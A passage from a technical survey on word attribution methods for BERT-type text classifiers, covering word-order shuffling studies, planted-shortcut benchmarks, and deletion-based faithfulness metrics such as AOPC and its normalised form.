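The percentages make the models look less sensitive to word order than they are. On every task except SST-2, one label is a rejection, such as "not entailment", and half of the examples have that label before shuffling. A model that rejects shuffled text will still give those examples the same label, whether or not it uses word order. If all of RTE's "not entailment" examples kept their label, an accuracy of 75.7% would mean that almost half of the "entailment" examples lost theirs. On QNLI, 71% of RoBERTa's positive examples kept their label through five different shuffles, compared with about 88% of its negative ones.

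The log odds, which an attribution divides among the words, can also change without changing the label. On SST-2, the models' average confidence in the label they chose fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. For a single review, that would lower the log odds from 4.6 to 3.2, and this drop of 1.4 is more than the whole output in the "not bad" example.

The noun swaps are hard to interpret for sentiment, because swapping two nouns in a review seldom changes whether it is favourable. They are more informative for QNLI. One question asked how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and the accompanying sentence mentioned that he managed Apollo. After the swap, the question asked how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, and RoBERTa still predicted that the sentence answered it, with a confidence of 0.99.

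Sensitivity also depends on how a model was trained, as well as on the task. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which they had swapped two words, then fine-tuned it on the usual tasks. Its sensitivity score rose from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE and from 0.31 to 0.46 on SST-2. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed (from 72.2% to 73.2% on RTE and from 94.5% to 94.2% on SST-2). Two classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how much they use word order.

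### Context without order

A model can ignore word order and still use context. For example, a classifier might lean towards "positive" whenever "not" and "bad" both occur, wherever they appear, and towards "negative" when only one of them does. Shuffling the words would never change its output, but the two words would still interact strongly. Low sensitivity to word order therefore removes one objection to word scores, but not the objection about interactions.

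Pham and colleagues found signs that predictions depend both on single words and on combinations of words. For sentiment, a single word was often enough to predict the label. They took the 523 SST-2 sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions and looked up each sentence's highest-scored word, according to LIME, in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The dictionary contained that word for 300 sentences, and its polarity matched the label in 293 of them. They infer that one word can predict at least 60% of the labels in the evaluation set, although the matches they counted cover only 293 of its 872 sentences.

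QNLI classifiers seem to compare words across the two texts. Pham and colleagues found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads link similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their order. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. A match requires both words, so it is an interaction between them.

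The heads' exact role is less clear. Removing them lowered accuracy to 77.9% on a sample with both labels, but accuracy on positive examples alone stayed near 91%, which implies about 65% on the negative ones. If the heads only supplied evidence that the sentence answers the question, removing them should have lowered accuracy more on the positive examples. Perhaps RoBERTa uses the lack of matches to reject an answer.

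### LIME scores before and after shuffling

Pham and colleagues also tested whether words keep their importance when the words around them move. They sampled examples that RoBERTa had still labelled correctly after each of five shuffles, and ran LIME on each text before and after shuffling. They report using 100 examples per task, although by their own figures only 90 RTE examples qualified. The mean size of a word's score, on LIME's scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. They conclude that fine-tuning had made the words' vectors much less contextual.

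This conclusion is too strong. "Manage" may keep its score after a shuffle because "managed" is still in the answer, in which case the score depends on context. The sample also favoured texts in which order matters little, because it included only examples whose labels had survived five shuffles. On CoLA, the models called nearly all shuffled sentences ungrammatical, so most of the surviving examples must have been ungrammatical before shuffling. A mean can also stay the same when individual scores change. If shuffling changed two words' scores from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.5, the mean would still be 0.3.

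The experiment also cannot show that LIME captures the effects of word order, because it used LIME to measure them. Similar scores before and after shuffling could mean that RoBERTa does not use word order, or that LIME does not detect what changed. Telling these explanations apart requires a classifier known to use order, such as one trained on a planted rule about which of two words comes first.

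### Putting the words back in a likely order

Randomly shuffling words removes their original order, but it also produces text unlike anything in BERT's training data, and either change could lower accuracy. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, added a condition that helps to separate the two, using GPT-2 to find a likely order for the words. Their procedure starts from a random arrangement, repeatedly cuts it into pieces and rearranges them, and keeps a new arrangement if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability. It stops after 128 steps without improvement.

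They fine-tuned BERT on normal text and tested it on each sentence in its original order, in random order and in the order that the procedure found. Unlike Pham and colleagues, they reordered both texts of a pair and included examples that BERT got wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Task | Original order | Random order | Inferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
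| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| QQP | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

On CoLA, Whitammer and colleagues found that the correlation between predictions and correct labels fell from 58.2 to 0.4 when the words were in random order, and recovered to 39.2. They conclude that trained models need word order to perform well, but that the order adds little information to the words themselves, because a language model can usually reconstruct a suitable order.

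These results are close to Pham and colleagues', although the two studies differ in whether they stress how much performance remains or how much is lost. On QQP, random word order reduced BERT's accuracy to 83% of its original level, and in Pham and colleagues' test 83% of correct predictions stayed correct.

The first half of Whitammer and colleagues' conclusion matters more for attribution, because an attribution explains what this classifier did with this text. BERT's output can still depend on the word order it received, even if another system could have restored that order from the words alone. Even in the third condition, BERT received an ordered sentence, often one close to the original. Human raters judged that more than half of the reordered Wikipedia sentences with fewer than 20 words and no punctuation were similar or identical in meaning to the originals.

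When the inferred order differs from the original, it can reverse who did what. In one example, Mao's essay furthers a thesis of Marx and Lenin, but in the reordered version their essay furthers his. SST-2 also recovered less than half of its loss, the smallest share of the six tasks in the table. The results don't show why, but one possible reason is that the procedure sometimes attaches "not" to a different word, turning "good, not bad" into "bad, not good".

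In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) argue that the predictions stay stable because word order often repeats what the words and their endings already convey. They measured how much information about the original sentence remained after scrambling and compared this with how often a model's prediction stayed the same. When little information remained, predictions still nearly always stayed the same on SST-2, but agreement fell almost to chance on RTE. A benchmark average therefore combines many texts in which order is redundant with some in which it is essential.

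### When only word order identifies the subject

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, separately examined sentences in which readers need word order to tell who did what. The nouns alone suggest who did the chopping in "The chef chopped the onion", but only their order does in "The onion chopped the chef". The researchers trained a probe for each layer of BERT to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 of each from ordinary sentences, then tested the probes separately on nouns in expected and unexpected roles.

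The probes were accurate for nouns in expected roles from the start of the network, before any layer had combined information from different words. For nouns in unexpected roles, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the probes became accurate only in later layers. Most nouns in ordinary text have expected roles, so average accuracy over all examples was high in every layer and hid this change.

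Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped the subject and object of the same sentence, so that both versions contained the same words. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy. To check that BERT was not just encoding whether a noun came early or late, they also trained and tested probes on shuffled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. This shuffling roughly preserves each word's position but breaks the grammar, and the probes' accuracy on nouns in unexpected roles fell to about chance.

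As with any probe, these results do not show that BERT uses the information. They also come from BERT before fine-tuning, and a sentiment classifier may not need to distinguish subjects from objects. But the edits to grammatical number described earlier changed which verb BERT predicted, so the model uses this kind of grammatical information in at least one task. Therefore, even though word order is usually irrelevant to BERT's predictions, someone explaining a single prediction cannot assume that it was irrelevant there.

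### Pre-training on shuffled text

Another group of experiments removed word order before the model learned anything. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained RoBERTa on sentences with their words in random order and then fine-tuned it on normal text. They also pre-trained a version without position vectors on normal text, which makes the model a bag of words. PAWS, in the last column, asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning:

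| Pre-training | SST-2 | QNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 93.8 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled sentences | 90.4 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 83.2 | 77.6 | 57.2 |
| None (random starting weights) | 82.0 | 62.2 | 56.6 |

Pre-training on shuffled text lowered accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points on average across all the tasks scored by accuracy. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) cites this as a sign that masked language models may rely on word order less than people think.

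However, the result shows only what a model needs from pre-training. The shuffled models still had position vectors, so the finished classifiers could have learned to use word order during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues checked this by shuffling the fine-tuning data as well and testing on normal text. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on the other tasks, so fine-tuning had supplied some of the information about order that those tasks need. Without fine-tuning, the shuffled model did much worse on grammar than the normal model. In Wikipedia sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, it ranked the correct verb form higher 59% of the time, compared with 91% for the normal model.

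Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffling had also left traces of order in the training text. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a word such as "unwatchable" stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring tokens belong together. From the shuffled model's vectors, a simple probe could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for the model without position vectors. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) reports that shuffling pieces of words instead of whole words can distort comparisons between languages.

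Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the same models on tasks outside GLUE. Pre-training on shuffled text lowered scores by less than 2 points on average on two of them, but by about 8 on a larger group. One of these tasks, WinoGrande, is similar to working out who "he" refers to in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, and guessing would give about 50%. Its designers had filtered out examples that a model could solve from word associations alone. The losses on GLUE may therefore be small more because of its tasks than because of the models.

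### Masked-word prediction and newer encoders

Before fine-tuning, BERT-type models depend much more on word order. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word per sentence and tested whether multilingual BERT could predict it. In English, it succeeded 21.9% of the time with the original order, 12.3% with only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs shuffled, and 1.6% with all the words shuffled. Full shuffling caused a similarly large drop for XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and for both models in German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

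These figures don't apply directly to classifiers, because the gap moved along with the other words, and naming the exact word for a particular place is a much stricter test than choosing between two labels. *What BERT is not* (2019) reports a milder test that shuffled only the sentence before the one with the gap. BERT's accuracy dropped notably, but some of its answers stayed correct. Feldman and colleagues warn that their results may not predict how fine-tuned models behave.

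Shuffling a text's words also changes BERT's hidden vectors. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared BERT's average vector for a text before and after shuffling. The cosine similarity was 0.89 when blocks of eight words stayed intact and 0.72 when every word could move. A classifier can still return the same label if its output layer is insensitive to the directions in which the vectors changed, so a model may represent word order in detail but hardly use it to classify sentiment.

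Nearly all the evidence on fine-tuned classifiers comes from models released between 2018 and 2020. Feldman and colleagues leave newer models to future work, and nobody appears to have published a comparable shuffling test of ModernBERT, an encoder released in late 2024. ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings, so its sensitivity to word order may differ from BERT's. Anyone who can query a classifier can test how much a single prediction depends on word order by swapping the words in question, shuffling the text a few dozen times, and recording the log odds as well as the label.

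## Tests in which the words the model relies on are known

Shuffling a review can show that a classifier depends on word order, but not whether an attribution has highlighted the words the classifier relies on. For an ordinary review, nobody knows which words those are. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT classifier trained on film reviews. In one sentence, the name "Eastwood" got the highest score of any token from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middle score from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on names would not know which method to trust.

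To test attribution methods, researchers add an artificial rule to the training data as a shortcut, check that the classifier follows it, and see whether each method ranks the rule's tokens at the top. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests important because they provide a known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot provide.

### Planting a rule in the training data

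Bastings and colleagues used SST-2, whose sentences average about 20 tokens, IMDB, whose film reviews are about ten times as long, and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. They invented tokens absent from the data, such as #0 and #1, and three rules for how these tokens determine a text's label. Under the single-token rule, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. Under the context rule, #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token also occurs in the text. Under the order rule, both #0 and #1 occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

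To make a synthetic example, they took a random text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random places, and replaced the text's label with the one the rule gives. A positive review could therefore get a negative label. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, they also inserted one token of the pair into some original texts without changing the labels, so that a model could not rely on that token alone.

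They then trained a BERT and an LSTM on each of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. On test sets in which every text followed the rule, BERT was at least 99.7% accurate and the LSTM at least 99.8%. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so the ordinary words did not predict the labels. The planted rules lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the rules.

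In about half of the balanced film-review examples, the rule gives the label that the review already had, so the planted tokens may not have been decisive. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with rules that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. The context rule was checked less completely, because every text in its test set contained the extra token. A model that ignored this token and used only #0 and #1 would also have scored 100%. The training data made that less likely, but accuracy on the test set cannot rule it out.

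### Precision and mean rank

Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scored tokens that are planted tokens, averaged over the test texts $D$:

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $\mathrm{top}_k(x)$ contains the $k$ highest-scored tokens of text $x$, and $G(x)$ contains its planted tokens. The value of $k$ is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the other two rules. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

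Suppose the order rule gives the text "#0 a dull #1 film" the label 0, and a method returns these scores:

| Place | Token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | #0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | dull | 0.4 |
| 3 | film | 0.1 |
| 4 | a | 0.0 |
| 5 | #1 | −0.3 |

One of the top two tokens is planted, so precision is ½. The other planted token, "#1", is ranked last of the five, so the rank is 5. A perfect ranking would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2. If "#1" were ranked last in a 200-token review, precision would still be ½, but the rank would be 200.

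### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 masked texts per explanation, and integrated gradients explained logits.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single token | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME, words replaced by [UNK] | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
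| LIME, words replaced by [MASK] | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.72 | – | – | – |
| LIME, words deleted | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline (LSTM: [UNK]) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

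For BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every planted token. Its mean rank was 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others on all three datasets, the best possible result. For the LSTM, it typically found only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its input to its output. Under the single-token rule, gradient times input always ranked the planted token first for the LSTM, but did so for BERT in only 43% of texts on average. A good result on one type of network is therefore little reason to trust a method on another.

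LIME did worse on the context and order rules than on the single-token rule, and the drop was about the same for the LSTM and BERT. This is likely because LIME masks about half the tokens at a time. When a rule needs two tokens, masking one has no effect if the other is already masked. Each token's average effect is then only about half that of a single decisive token, so ordinary words can outrank it more easily. If so, the two rules are harder because they need two tokens, and order adds little difficulty. This would also explain why LIME's averages for the two rules are so close.

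The number of masked texts and the choice of replacement also mattered. For the order rule on IMDB, increasing the number of masked texts from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision on BERT from 0.44 to 0.70, but a further increase to 3,000 added only 0.01. For the context rule on SST-2, precision was 0.88 with [UNK] and 0.62 with [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues think this is because BERT had seen [UNK] but not [MASK] during fine-tuning. Deleting words was usually worse than replacing them with [UNK], although it did slightly better on the long IMDB reviews.

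For gradients, configuration mattered even more. Taking the gradient's length gives 0.99, but averaging its entries gives 0.41 because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the entries, ranked a planted token first in only 12% to 13% of SST-2 texts. For integrated gradients, explaining probabilities instead of logits reduced BERT's single-token precision with the [MASK] baseline from 0.80 to 0.52. Taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 changed little.

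With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine cases. This is probably because BERT applies layer normalisation to its input vectors before the first layer, so shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the output almost unchanged. The gradient gets larger as the vectors shrink but keeps its direction, so averaging it along the path multiplies every word's score by about the same number and preserves the ranking. The LSTM has no such step, and the two methods gave different results on it.

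### Planted tokens at the bottom of the ranking

The low precision of gradient times input on BERT does not mean that it gave the planted tokens small scores. On SST-2 with the single-token rule, its precision was 0.29 and its mean rank 17. A token that the method finds has rank 1, so the average rank $r$ of those it misses follows from

$$17=0.29\times1+0.71\,r,\qquad r\approx 23.5$$

SST-2 texts average about 20 tokens, or slightly more once BERT has split some words, so the missed tokens ranked near the very bottom. The same calculation for IMDB gives a rank of about 257, whereas a random order would put a token near the middle, at about 120. Bastings and colleagues ranked tokens by signed score, with evidence for the predicted label first. Gradient times input therefore seems to have given most of the missed tokens large scores with the wrong sign.

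LIME's misses on long reviews look similar. For the context rule on IMDB, its precision with [UNK] was 0.77, so it missed one or more tokens in at most 46% of reviews. But its mean rank was 97, so the lower-ranked token in those reviews must have ranked about 208th or worse on average.

The gradient norm cannot make this mistake because it has no sign. This may explain part of its lead, and LIME or gradient times input might have come closer if tokens had been ranked by the absolute size of their scores. Bastings and colleagues do not report results for that ranking. A developer looking for suspicious words would probably notice a token in the strongest shade of either colour, but would misread its effect if the sign was wrong.

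### Finding both tokens without explaining their order

Under the order rule, "#0 … #1" and "#1 … #0" have opposite labels. Precision at $k$ measures only whether a method highlights the right tokens, so a method with a perfect score highlights the same two in both cases without showing that swapping them would reverse the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that word scores show neither a model's logic nor the interactions between its inputs. They also doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule about position from a dozen highlights.

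Whether a method had access to the model's gradients also mattered less than how it turned them into a score. The best method for BERT used gradients, but LIME, which uses only the model's outputs, found more planted tokens than any version of integrated gradients or gradient times input.

A planted rule is also much simpler than ordinary language. The invented tokens have no other meaning, and the synthetic examples, which make up a sixth of the training texts, never break the rule. The word "not", by contrast, can reverse the meaning of some words, weaken that of others and leave others unchanged. The figures come from a single training run per model, so they do not show how much the ranking would vary between runs.

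### Names as shortcuts

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* criticises invented tokens as extreme cases and uses actors' names instead. The test used a GPT-2 classifier trained on film reviews in which one name occurred only with positive labels and another only with negative ones. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name paired with negative labels into positive reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%. When the names appeared in 1% of the reviews, the classifier almost always predicted the label paired with the name.

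At 0.3%, the name influences the label without always deciding it, so it isn't necessarily the most important word in every review. The researchers therefore scored the "negative" actor and a random name in the same positive reviews, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two. They used absolute scores, so wrong signs didn't matter. LIME did better than integrated gradients, as in the tests with invented tokens. A new method that traces the output of particular attention heads back to words separated the names about as well as LIME. It left a wider gap between their scores and needed one pass through the network instead of 3,000. But the researchers designed it after studying how this kind of classifier processes these names, so it may do less well on other shortcuts.

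### Texts joined from sentences with different labels

Combining ordinary texts can also create a test with a known answer, without changing the training data. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joined sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly, half from the class to be explained and half from other classes, in random order. Evidence for the class should lie in its own sentences, and evidence against it in the others.

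Their score adds up the positive and negative attributions in each sentence and divides both sums by the sentence's length. If $P$ and $N$ are the resulting sizes of the positive and negative parts, with "in" for sentences of the explained class and "out" for the rest, the score is

$$\text{TextFocus}=\frac{P_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}}}{P_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{in}}+P_{\text{out}}+N_{\text{out}}}$$

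The printed formula adds the negative attribution scores without taking their absolute values, which does not match the paper's description of the measure. Suppose a positive sentence has $P=0.75$ and $N=0.25$, and a negative one has $P=0.2$ and $N=0.4$. For the positive class, the measure is then (0.75 + 0.4)/1.6 = 0.72. Attribution scores with random signs give about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues tested classifiers built on DistilBERT:

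| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, [UNK] baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The bottom two rows fit the evidence from the planted tokens that gradient times input often gets the sign wrong in BERT-type models. LIME did well in both tests. Integrated gradients did much better here than with planted tokens. One reason may be the [UNK] baseline, which Bastings and colleagues did not try with BERT. Another may be that Mariotti and colleagues added steps until the scores summed to the change in output with an error below 1%. The gradient norm was not in the comparison, and this measure would not suit it because its scores are never negative. Even if it finds the decisive words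 in every sentence, it can do better than 0.5 only by giving higher scores to the explained class's sentences.

The built-in answer is also coarser, because it identifies the sentence but not the word. A positive review may contain a complaint, and a method that correctly scores the complaint as negative then loses points. The joined text is also out of distribution for a classifier trained on single texts. Mariotti and colleagues checked for side effects by joining copies of the same sentence, and found that its words had nearly the same ranking in every copy. With untrained weights, integrated gradients scored 0.51, so the high scores depend on what the classifier has learned. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tests SHAP and LIME in a similar way, using documents that mix human-written and machine-written text. A method gets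 a point if its highest-scored token comes from a part whose true source matches the detector's label for the whole document.

### Gendered words and the choice of a right answer

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested BERT on a rule that depends on grammar. They wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from plot summaries on Wikipedia, which BERT had to tell apart. In an easier set, they changed all the gendered words. In a harder one, they changed only the ones referring to the subject, so that "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The classifier has to ignore "Aunt", which requires it to use some of the sentence's structure. The fully fine-tuned BERT was 98.8% accurate on the harder set.

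The measure was the share of a sentence's total score that falls on the changed words. Integrated gradients did best for every version of BERT. LIME and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, were also near the top. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder set and often exceeded it on the easier one. Plain gradients were not among the best, but this measure differs from precision at $k$, because a method that gives every word some score will do badly even if its ranking is right. For example, if the changed word "she" scores 3 and 19 other words score 1 each, precision at 1 is perfect, but the share on "she" is 3/22, or 0.14.

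A more basic difference from a planted shortcut is that Wilming and colleagues define the right words as those associated with the label in the data, and they acknowledge that these may not be the words the model uses. If "Aunt" makes BERT more likely to predict "female", a faithful explanation should highlight it, but this benchmark would count that as an error. The highest score went to a comparison method that measures how each word varies with the label across the dataset and does not use BERT. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about whether explanations find informative words than about whether they are faithful.

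### Networks built by hand

Researchers can also set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. Hao built two such LSTMs in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020). Both detect whether certain letters occur in a given order, such as "a" before "b", with or without other letters between them. One keeps counts, and the other moves through a fixed set of states. For the input "aacb", Hao expected an explanation to highlight both copies of "a" and the "b". Occlusion, two simple gradient methods, integrated gradients and relevance propagation each highlighted "c" or missed an "a" in at least one of the networks.

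Whether some of these are errors depends on what counts as relevant. Either "a" is enough without the other, so it is reasonable for occlusion to give each a score of zero, as it did with "superb" and "brilliant". Highlighting "c" is harder to justify, because "c" is not in any of the listed pairs that occur in "aacb".

*Tracr* (2023) does the same for transformers, with a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. According to the paper, compiled models are simpler than trained ones, and results on them may not carry over. An attribution method that fails on a compiled model has a clear fault, but success there doesn't show that the method will work on BERT.

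### Larger models that answer from a passage

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied the idea to text generators with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave a model a passage that contradicts what it has memorised, for example one stating that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that word.

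They compared occlusion, integrated gradients, attention weights and a new method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that does most to favour one answer over its rival and uses that head's weights as word scores. They scored each method as one divided by the answer's rank, so third place scores 0.33. With one contradictory passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for occlusion. Attention weights from a head in the last layer did worst.

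The ranking of the methods changed when the scores were used to tell whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. The five highest scores from occlusion typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight's about 17%, but those from integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%. The settings for integrated gradients, a padding baseline and ten steps, may have lowered its result, since the padding baseline also did badly with planted tokens in BERT. MechLight had an advantage in this part of the test because it selects its head differently for answers from the passage and answers from memory, the same distinction its scores are then supposed to reveal.

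All four methods got worse as passages grew longer. With two long passages, occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern after swapping the passages, but they could not tell how much of it came from the models and how much from the methods.

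## What deletion tests and agreement between methods can show

For ordinary predictions, researchers have no planted tokens to check attributions against, so they mostly use deletion tests. They also compare methods, on the theory that working methods should highlight the same words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most deletion tests use two measures that DeYoung and colleagues set out in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted label falls when the highest-scored words are removed first. A large fall suggests the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when the lowest-scored words are removed first, so the highest-scored ones remain longest. A small fall is better for this measure because it suggests the remaining words were enough for the prediction.

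The usual summary of either test is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall over all $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus 1..i})\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability for the full text and $f(x_{\setminus 1..i})$ the probability without the first $i$ words in the order of removal. Suppose a three-word text starts at 0.9, and removing its words one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The comprehensiveness is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.57. Removing the same words in the opposite order might give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, for a sufficiency of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7)/3 = 0.33. Both orders end at 0.2 because no words are left.

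In deletion tests, some researchers remove text until none is left, while others stop at 20% or 50%, so scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

### Why 0.25 can be a good score or a bad one

A perfect explanation does not get the same score for every classifier. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with four toy classifiers. Each takes four words and outputs 1 when all of them are present:

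| Toy classifier | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Adds 0.7 for either word of one pair and 0.3 for either word of another | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.7 for both words of one pair and 0.3 for both words of another | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the first two classifiers, the correct word scores are the weights. Removing words in the order of these weights gives the highest possible comprehensiveness, which is 0.75 for one classifier and 0.90 for the other. A perfect explanation therefore scores lower on a classifier that spreads its evidence over more words. Interactions between words also affect the highest possible score. When either word of a pair is enough, as with "superb" and "brilliant", removing one of them has no effect, and no ranking can score above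 0.60.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score between its limits for the particular model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The correct ranking now has a comprehensiveness of 1 for both additive classifiers. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and a ten-word text has 3.6 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. With BERT on a fast graphics processor, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for 512.

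The limits also differ widely between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalised scores across models.

Comparing attribution methods on a single model is safer than comparing models. On longer Yelp reviews, normalising the sufficiency scores changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods, with rank correlations between the original and normalised scores of 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Most of the other results followed this pattern. The main exception was sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply the other. There, normalisation slightly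 changed the ranking of methods but not the ranking of models.

A low score can also reflect sensible behaviour by the classifier. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked words from the highest-scored down until the label changed. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers were almost equally accurate at detecting toxic Wikipedia comments (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7). But for 86% of texts, no amount of masking changed RoBERTa's label, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment should not normally make it toxic. RoBERTa's poor score on this test is therefore not evidence that its predictions are harder to explain.

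### Which methods do best on BERT

An often-cited comparison by Atanasova and colleagues in 2020 favoured gradients. According to Crothers and colleagues, it found that for transformers, gradient methods agreed best with human annotations and best identified the words whose removal hurt performance most. Later comparisons have mostly favoured LIME and Shapley values. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, measured comprehensiveness for BERT classifiers of film reviews, news topics and hate speech:

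| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Hate speech on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Most methods got their best comprehensiveness scores on the hate-speech classifier, even though it was only 54% accurate on a task with two labels. This can happen because comprehensiveness measures whether a method finds the words a classifier responds to, and a classifier can respond strongly to the wrong words.

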